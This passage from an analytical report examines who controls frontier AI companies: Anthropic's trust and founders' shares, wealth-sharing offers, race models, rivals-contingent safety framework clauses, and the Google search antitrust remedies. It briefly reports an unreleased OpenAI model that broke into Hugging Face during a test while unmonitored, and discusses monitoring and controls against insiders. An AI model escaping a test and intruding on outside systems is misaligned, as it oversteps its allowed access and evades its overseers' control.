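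Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the purpose for which he gave it money, and asked the court to stop the restructuring. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and the new structure was still in place in November 2026. Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, and would benefit if OpenAI had more trouble raising capital. A rival may enforce a company's promises when nobody else will, but it is unlikely to ask for rules that would also apply to itself.

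### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, exists to balance the public's interests against the stockholders', as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The trust elects directors through a special share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three of five. The trust now has the right to elect four of seven.

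The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Lichtenberg reports that in late October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

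A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its majority on the board. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three others. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions at Anthropic under an agreement that nobody outside has seen. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring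 management to ask the board before releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, they could not forbid it themselves. They could try to persuade the directors they had elected, four of whom, voting together, could order a delay or dismiss Amodei. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. This could work for a decision that takes months, such as whether to sell a new class of model to armies, but it would be slow for a release planned for the following week.

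Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might leave the trustees with little real power. Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. The provision reassures investors but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

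Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for the share offering as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside investors would then have less influence than before, and the outcome would depend on the staff, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Many employees have become very rich through their shares, so a trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model could not count on their support.

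### The founders' share

The founders' special share was new in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had no extra voting power before, and that the share was meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL). It also tells buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

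The founders' votes fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose this voting power once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups that face election in different years, so that a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

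Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control of the board has allowed a senior manager to help choose directors.

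These arrangements protect Anthropic's mission from investors much better than they protect the public from Anthropic's founders. Giving seven committed founders half the votes is a sensible guard against shareholders pushing the company to take risks for profit. But it also adds to the danger that a few people will control very powerful AI, and only the trust can check the founders' power.

Anthropic's trust gained its majority during the years of fiercest competition, which counts against the decision version of the claim that the race crowds out governance. Anthropic needed public shareholders because compute is so expensive, and its founders chose extra votes to protect themselves from those shareholders. But many founders make that choice without any AI race. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to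 figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

Competition may still limit what the trust can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because companies without guardians will rush to take whatever business the guarded ones turn down. If Anthropic's trustees delayed a model for three months, OpenAI or Google might release something just as dangerous in the meantime. Knowing this, the trustees would find it harder to insist on a delay.

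### Three offers to share the wealth

In autumn 2026, three AI companies or their leaders offered the public part of the industry's gains. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe these offers as competing answers to the question of who should control the money.

Anthropic put about 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a fund for public benefit. Together with earlier pledges by founders and employees, roughly 20% of its shares would go to good causes. The fund may give to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz. Altman has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which could pay returns to citizens as Alaska does with its oil money. The idea is preliminary and would probably need congressional approval. When Anthropic announced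 its fund, Musk said the company should hand out shares "directly to the public". The day after the announcement, he promised every American child one share of SpaceX, a gift worth $10.5 billion in total, or just over $140 per child.

The offers look different when set beside the arrangements that carry votes:

| Holder | Economic stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints and removes every director |
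| Anthropic's trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Anthropic's founders | About 10%, or 2% after their pledges | 50.1% on most matters, including the other three directors |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About 5% | None, except where the law requires them |
| US government, in Altman's proposal | 5% of OpenAI | Not specified |
| American children, in Musk's promise | One SpaceX share each | Too scattered to matter |

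Anthropic's fund holds the same non-voting class of shares as Amazon and Google. It could become one of the largest charities in history without being able to elect a director or delay a model's release. Even if the SpaceX shares come with votes, tens of millions of children with one share each would find it almost impossible to act together. These offers would provide income, which could do a lot of good. If AI replaces many jobs, a family may care more about a regular payment than a shareholder vote. But the payments would leave the companies' leaders with as much control as before.

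Government stakes in AI companies could even weaken outside regulation. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever it passed a rule that reduced OpenAI's profits. If the stake were held in a fund that paid citizens every year, voters would lose money too. On a hypothetical profit of $200 billion, a rule that cut profits by a tenth would cost a 5% owner $1 billion a year, if the company paid out all its profits. That is a small sum for the federal government, but a politician could easily present it as money taken from every household. Taxes on corporate profits already create some of this conflict. A stake in one company would increase it, because the government would also have a reason to favour that company over its rivals.

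Competition seems to have encouraged the offers. Musk made his in direct response to Anthropic's, and a company asking for the public's trust doesn't want to look less generous than its rivals. None of the three has yet offered the public seats on its board.

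## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which lists the dangers the company tests its models for and the protections it promises. All three frameworks let the company do less if its rivals do less. These clauses are unusually direct evidence on whether competition makes companies drop safeguards, because the companies wrote them.

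### Why both companies might ship early

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model that needs three more months of safety testing. Each can delay the release or ship early. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's, in points that combine profit with whatever else the companies care about.

| | B delays | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A ships early | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

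If B delays, A gets 10 by shipping early and 8 by delaying. If B ships early, A gets 5 by shipping early and 2 by delaying. A therefore does better by shipping early whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both ship early and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to delay does little good, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains 2 points by breaking its own.

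Now suppose a regulator imposes a 4-point penalty on any company that ships early. Shipping early then brings 6 points if the rival delays and 1 if the rival ships. Delaying still brings 8 and 2 respectively, so each company does better to delay whatever the other does. Both therefore delay, and neither is penalised.

With a smaller penalty of 2.5 points, a company whose rival delays would get 7.5 by shipping early and 8 by delaying. If its rival ships, it would get 2.5 by shipping and 2 by delaying. Each company would therefore delay only if it expected the other to delay, and conditional promises and outside inspectors could work in that situation. Lawsuits or departing customers could have the same effect as a regulator's penalty.

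Writers disagree about whether AI developers face these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest because it makes accidents more likely and provokes others to race. Suppose any early release does 3 points of expected damage to both companies. If its rival delays, A now gets 7 by shipping and 8 by delaying. But if its rival ships, the damage happens anyway, and A gets 2 by shipping and minus 1 by delaying. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore keep both companies delaying, but it gives neither a reason to delay once the other has shipped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that when coming first brings a large advantage, competitors race however large the catastrophe is.

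### A model of how much safety survives

A company can keep some of its safety work and cut the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race in which each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

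In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* (its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins) by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a higher μ makes it safer.

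The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, which means a team could make up for the largest possible capability gap by dropping all its safety work.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

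Surprisingly, the race becomes less safe when developers know each other's capabilities. The leader then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so developers are less careful in a close race. At full enmity, for example, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. AI developers already know much about each other's capabilities, since anyone can compare their released models on public benchmarks.

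These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team takes the whole prize, safety work always slows a team down, and no government or customer punishes carelessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. In practice, several companies earn tens of billions of dollars at once, and an accident may do the most harm to the company that caused it. The finding about the number of teams also has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to neglect safety. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about close races and large prizes than to want fewer developers.

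### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The only reason OpenAI gave was that it might need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

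Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Still, OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would let outsiders see when it used the clause. The framework may have been loose enough even without the clause. Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the text permits and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations but its leaders make the final decision, so the leaders hardly need to cite a rival's conduct to use that discretion.

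In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to two events. A new model, Astra, had come close to the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the April 2025 framework to judge Astra. It confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said that this required stronger safeguards.

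### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic made a larger change. In September 2023 it promised in its policy not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated this in May 2025, but the company withdrew the promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

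The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains at greater length that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic fears getting the 2 in the payoff example. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

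This is the clearest case so far of competition weakening a safeguard, because the company named competition as the reason in its own policy. But Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do, and no particular move by OpenAI or Google forced it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports another argument for the change, which doesn't depend on competition. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the commitments and advocated the new policy, thinks specific commitments were a mistake in the first place.

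Anthropic also added promises under which its rivals' positions can require it to delay. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that either could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. But it does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. METR's estimate that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year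 suggests that the company may not be far from its threshold.

Anthropic can also justify a risky model partly by arguing that rivals' models already pose much the same danger. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy. This gives the trustees a veto in one of the cases where competition matters most, but the board need only consult them before changing the policy itself.

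Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped giving the full report to all staff with regular clearance and promised instead that at least 200 employees would see it. For this change the company cited sensitive information and its own growth, not its rivals.

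*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, because a false pledge is worse than none for anyone who relies on it, and each public withdrawal gives the next company a precedent.

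### Google's comparisons with other models

Google's clauses get less attention and cover more of its ordinary decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company consider the safeguards on other public models when it decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little danger. It can also accept weaker security against theft than it recommends, as long as comparable models are no better protected. For a system that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends very strong security but says the whole field must adopt it.

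In one part of its framework, Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for assessing its own protections. That part covers models that might themselves undermine human control or could greatly speed up AI research. Perhaps the company thinks a rival's poorly protected model does not make its own any less dangerous in those cases.

Google says that many protections have much less value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The list of changes for the latest version, from April 2026, does not mention rivals but does include "more detail on our risk management process". The comparisons with rivals may therefore be new, or Google may have made them before without describing them. Google does not promise to announce when a comparison has influenced a decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier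 Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the section on governance thin and says that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

| Company | What a rival's conduct can change | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective |
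| Anthropic (February 2026, revised July) | Anthropic need not meet its industry-wide recommendations alone, and may cite rivals' risks to justify its own | Publish a comparison, and get approval from the board and trust if the argument is a major one |
| Google (April 2026) | Google may accept more risk of misuse, or weaker security, if similar models have weak protections | Get approval from an internal body for releases |

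### When every company adds only a little risk

All three companies consider how much extra risk one more model would add. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% while every capable model has good safeguards. If one company releases a model without safeguards, the chance rises to 5%. A second such model raises it only to 5.5%, because most attackers already have what they need. The second company can truthfully say that it has added very little risk. The first can now say the same, because restoring its safeguards would send attackers to the other model. By this reasoning, each company is responsible for only half a percentage point of the 4.5 points they have added together.

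OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this problem, because two companies that each promise to be safer than the other cannot keep weakening their safeguards to match each other. But a third company that makes no such promise could still lower the standard for both, as could open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so Google could apply the comparison permitted by its framework to all but its newest systems.

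### What OpenAI did in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was a serious failure, but it is poor evidence that competition weakens safety, because a monopolist could have made the same mistake. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In response, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing each job needs. OpenAI accepted the delays and extra computing in the year Anthropic caught up with it in revenue, which counts against the idea that a close race always weakens safeguards. But it did so only after an embarrassing accident,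 and Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out accidents small enough to learn from.

When Altman backed proposals to slow AI development in September 2026, he said that keeping up confidence in American AI companies was worth the cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). If lost confidence means lost sales, customers penalise companies for shipping early, as in the payoff example. But they did not obviously penalise Anthropic for withdrawing its pledge, since its revenue grew very fast in the following months. Customers may care more about the product than about such pledges. A bank that lets an agent work on its records has good reason to pay for one that will not delete them. But that reliability protects the bank and does little for people who might be harmed by someone else using the same model.

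Other events at OpenAI point toward weaker safeguards. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The New York Times reported in the autumn that OpenAI executives had set aside internal warnings. Managers in every industry sometimes overrule their own experts, so this report supports the critics' claim only if the executives acted because of pressure from a rival.

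On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

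Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess the company's models and safeguards on its premises. The announcement does not settle who was right about the dismissals, since a company can welcome an evaluator and still punish employees who talk to that evaluator without permission. Neither side's account mentions a competitor. The dismissals matter more for their possible effect on employees, who are a weaker check on a company's misuse of its own models if they think speaking up could get them fired.

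### Misuse of power by the company itself

Weaker safety policy is a different problem from neglect of concentrated power. The frameworks mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that escapes human control. A company could follow such a framework fully and still gain more power over other people. Some safeguards even help it do so, because strong security against theft also protects its lead over rivals. Releasing a model's weights publicly would spread power but remove most of the protections against misuse. So when a company drops a safeguard because of competition, its power may grow, shrink or stay the same.

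Anthropic comes closest to treating its own leaders as a possible danger. For companies whose AI can automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much additional catastrophic harm. These controls would probably have to restrict every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For itself, it plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from its published principles for Claude. The search could expose an attempt to make a model secretly loyal to one person, unless that person also controlled the search.

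Google says its ordinary controls, such as background checks and limits on access, are enough for now to deal with insider misuse in the areas where it fears misuse. Background checks are a sensible precaution against a dishonest engineer but are of little use against the people who run the company. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI says it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities, and it does not include misuse by its own leadership. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and into other rules, including limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

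OpenAI does discuss concentrated power in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The standards would suit a company in a prisoner's dilemma because they would bind its rivals too. But competition cannot stop OpenAI's leaders from misusing a model they keep for themselves.

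## The Google search case and the inquiries into AI partnerships

Altman and Brockman say competition prevents a concentration of power, but it can do so only if somebody protects it. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets courts and regulators cancel a company's contracts, block its mergers or break it up. However, a judge who sees new companies competing hard for customers may decide that the market is already correcting itself, so a race can be a legal reason to intervene less. Judges have to publish their reasons, so readers can check how much the AI race mattered in the largest recent case, against Google.

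### How Google kept its monopoly

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, forbids a company to keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, although it may legally win one with a better product.

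Google did this by paying to be the default search engine. It paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion in 2021, according to the court's September 2025 remedies decision (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). Half of all American searches were made through defaults covered by these contracts, and another 20% came through Google's Chrome browser on devices where people had downloaded it themselves. Rivals handled fewer searches, so they learned less about what people wanted and their results stayed worse, which gave Apple and the others a good reason to choose Google again. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

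### What the government asked for and got

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, stop paying for default positions and share search data with competitors. It also wanted Google to sell Android after five years if competition had not recovered. Its first proposal, in November 2024, would also have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025, before the judge ruled, the Justice Department withdrew that demand, citing possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

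Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing put them at the centre. He decided the main requests as follows:

| Request | Decision | Main reason | Effect of AI competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Ordered | The contracts had shut out rivals | Extended the order to Google's AI products |
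| Share search data | Ordered, with less data | Google had gained data illegally | Made AI companies eligible |
| Supply search results and ads to rivals | Ordered, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Rivals need them while they build their own systems | Made AI companies eligible |
| Sell Chrome | Refused | Too weak a link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance | None |
| Sell Android later if necessary | Refused | No evidence that it would work | None |
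| Stop paying for default positions | Refused for now | Harm to phone makers, browsers and consumers | Counted against the request |
| Stop favouring its own products | Refused | The trial had not found this illegal | Counted against the request |
| Give notice of AI investments | Refused | Unrelated to the illegal contracts | None |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused | Courts should not design products, and the benefit was unproven | None |

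The orders last six years. Google may still pay for default positions, but each partner must be free to end the deal after a year. A technical committee helps the government enforce the judgment.

### Where AI helped Google

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome for reasons unrelated to AI. Since an appeals court overturned the break-up of Microsoft in 2001, courts have required clear evidence that a company's dominance comes from illegal conduct, rather than a good product, before splitting it up. Mehta thought Google owed too much of its success to search quality and steady innovation to meet that standard. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy", because Chrome depends on Google's engineers and data centres, and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States.

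AI mattered more to the decision on payments. Mehta objected to a ban mainly because it could harm others. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business, and phone makers warned of higher prices. Apple would probably have kept Google as its default without being paid, since its customers preferred it. Google would then have received the same searches and saved the roughly $20 billion a year it was paying Apple. These objections would have applied without any AI companies, but Mehta added that allowing the payments was "more palatable now" than at the end of the first trial, because AI companies with enormous funding had become able to challenge Google.

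The government's economist estimated that selling Chrome would move about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals, and that a ban on payments could move up to 31%. Mehta found the second estimate too speculative, but even half of it would be about twice the estimate for selling Chrome. The ban may therefore have been the most powerful remedy available, and AI counted against it.

Mehta also rejected a rule that would have stopped Google from favouring its own products. Microsoft, Meta and xAI all build their chatbots into their other services, and he refused to "hobble Google's competitiveness" by forbidding only Google to do so. The request would probably have failed anyway, because the government had not shown at trial that such favouritism was illegal and had little evidence of harm.

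Mehta's use of AI is harder to follow in his response to Google's own proposal, which was only to end its exclusive contracts. Google argued that AI had already made search more competitive. Mehta disagreed, writing that AI "has not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics". Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, and as far as he knew had gained no market share. So AI was too weak a competitor to make further orders unnecessary, but promising enough to help justify leaving the payments in place. These positions are compatible if AI was a future threat rather than a present one. But the decision on payments then rests partly on a forecast, and Mehta admitted that looking into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte". He said he was prepared to reconsider banning the payments if competition did not substantially recover.

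### Where AI hurt Google

Chatbots give more accurate and current answers when they look up search results first, a technique called grounding. OpenAI asked Google to partner with it on this, and Google declined. Under Mehta's orders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity can apply to buy Google's search results and to receive some of its data about web pages and users. He rewrote the government's definition of a competitor so that these companies could qualify. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, although the trial had been about search.

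Google tried to narrow the orders while the parties were drafting the final judgment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a second ruling on 5 December 2025, also titled *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). It said the judgment covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. This excludes AI features in products such as Google Photos. Judge Mehta accepted Google's request that competitors prove every year that they still plan to compete, so that nobody can collect the data under false pretences. He deferred to the government where doubts remained after he had weighed the evidence.

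AI competition therefore both widened and weakened the remedy. Without that competition, Mehta might have banned the payments, but he would have had no reason to help OpenAI get Google's search results. That help is a gain for people who worry mainly about Google, but it does less for those who worry about frontier developers in general, since it takes an advantage from one of them and gives part of it to two others.

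### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026. It warned that sharing its data would devastate its ability to compete in AI, according to an article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed on 3 February, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

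Google also disputes the original verdict. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the company's claim that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", because Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that served their users best. If the appeals court agrees, there will be no violation to remedy, and all the orders will end, including those that help AI companies.

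The government is concentrating on the payments. In its July brief, summarised in MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), it argues that Mehta made a legal error because he "never determined whether a payment ban was needed". He had weighed the harm a ban might do, but a court cannot know what it gives up by refusing a ban unless it has decided whether competition can recover without one. The states, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, warn that Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, supports them. It points out in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) that Mehta's second decision left in place the payments he had condemned in his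 first.

Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the existing orders.

### Old dominance or new competition

Critics think the judge was too lenient about Google's search monopoly because of new competition from generative AI. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a former Google employee, argues in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (2025) that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its power in search into dominance in generative AI. The JOLT Digest article argues that Google built its AI business partly on data it gathered through illegal contracts, so it has little basis for objecting that losing the data would hurt its AI.

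The free-market Reason Foundation takes the opposite view in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. It says that AI disrupted Google's main business while the court was still deciding what to do, and that this shows innovation moves faster than the courts.

The defenders are right that a real competitor had entered the market. Mehta cites OpenAI's calculation that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Google's own estimate for March 2025 gave ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million. Google had not created this competitor and could not control it. An Apple executive also testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

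But the evidence that chatbots threatened Google's search monopoly was weaker. AI summaries had increased Google's American searches by 1.5% to 2%, so AI may have been strengthening the monopoly as well as weakening it. Mehta's finding that the AI field was "highly competitive" relied heavily on two Google managers and an expert witness for Google, although an OpenAI executive agreed with them. A market in which one company has 85% of sales or users is not obviously competitive. Its competitiveness depended on whether others could still overtake that company, and Anthropic did so in revenue the following year.

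Apple began adding ChatGPT to its devices in December 2024, but in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. To critics, this looks like the two companies extending their search alliance into AI. But Apple said it had compared the options and found Google's technology the most capable, which is how a competitive market should work. Mehta's judgment allows such deals as long as they are not exclusive.

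Another explanation for the mild remedy, including the ruling on Chrome, is that American judges are reluctant to break up companies whether or not there is an AI race. American enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The case against Meta failed in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta had to compete with TikTok and YouTube, and in 2026 a judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business.

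The search case gives limited support to the decision version of crowding out. Competition in AI gave Mehta an additional reason to refuse one important remedy, but nobody can know whether he would have ordered it otherwise. The appeals are evidence against the framing version. President Trump's government describes AI as a race for global dominance, yet its Justice Department is asking for harsher treatment of Google, one of America's leading AI companies.

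### Investments that return as cloud bills

Google also has power over AI through its investments. It owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and competes with it. Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI. These three partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment by January 2025, according to a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summary.

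Much of the money goes back to the investor. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* calls this "circular spending", meaning that a start-up uses an investor's money to buy the investor's services. Suppose a cloud company pays $4 billion for shares in an AI developer, and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the company's cloud. If the service costs $2 billion to provide, the cloud company makes a $1 billion profit on it, so it has in effect paid $3 billion for shares that would cost a pension fund $4 billion. It can therefore outbid the pension fund, provided it has spare capacity it could not otherwise have sold. It can also report $3 billion of cloud sales that it financed itself.

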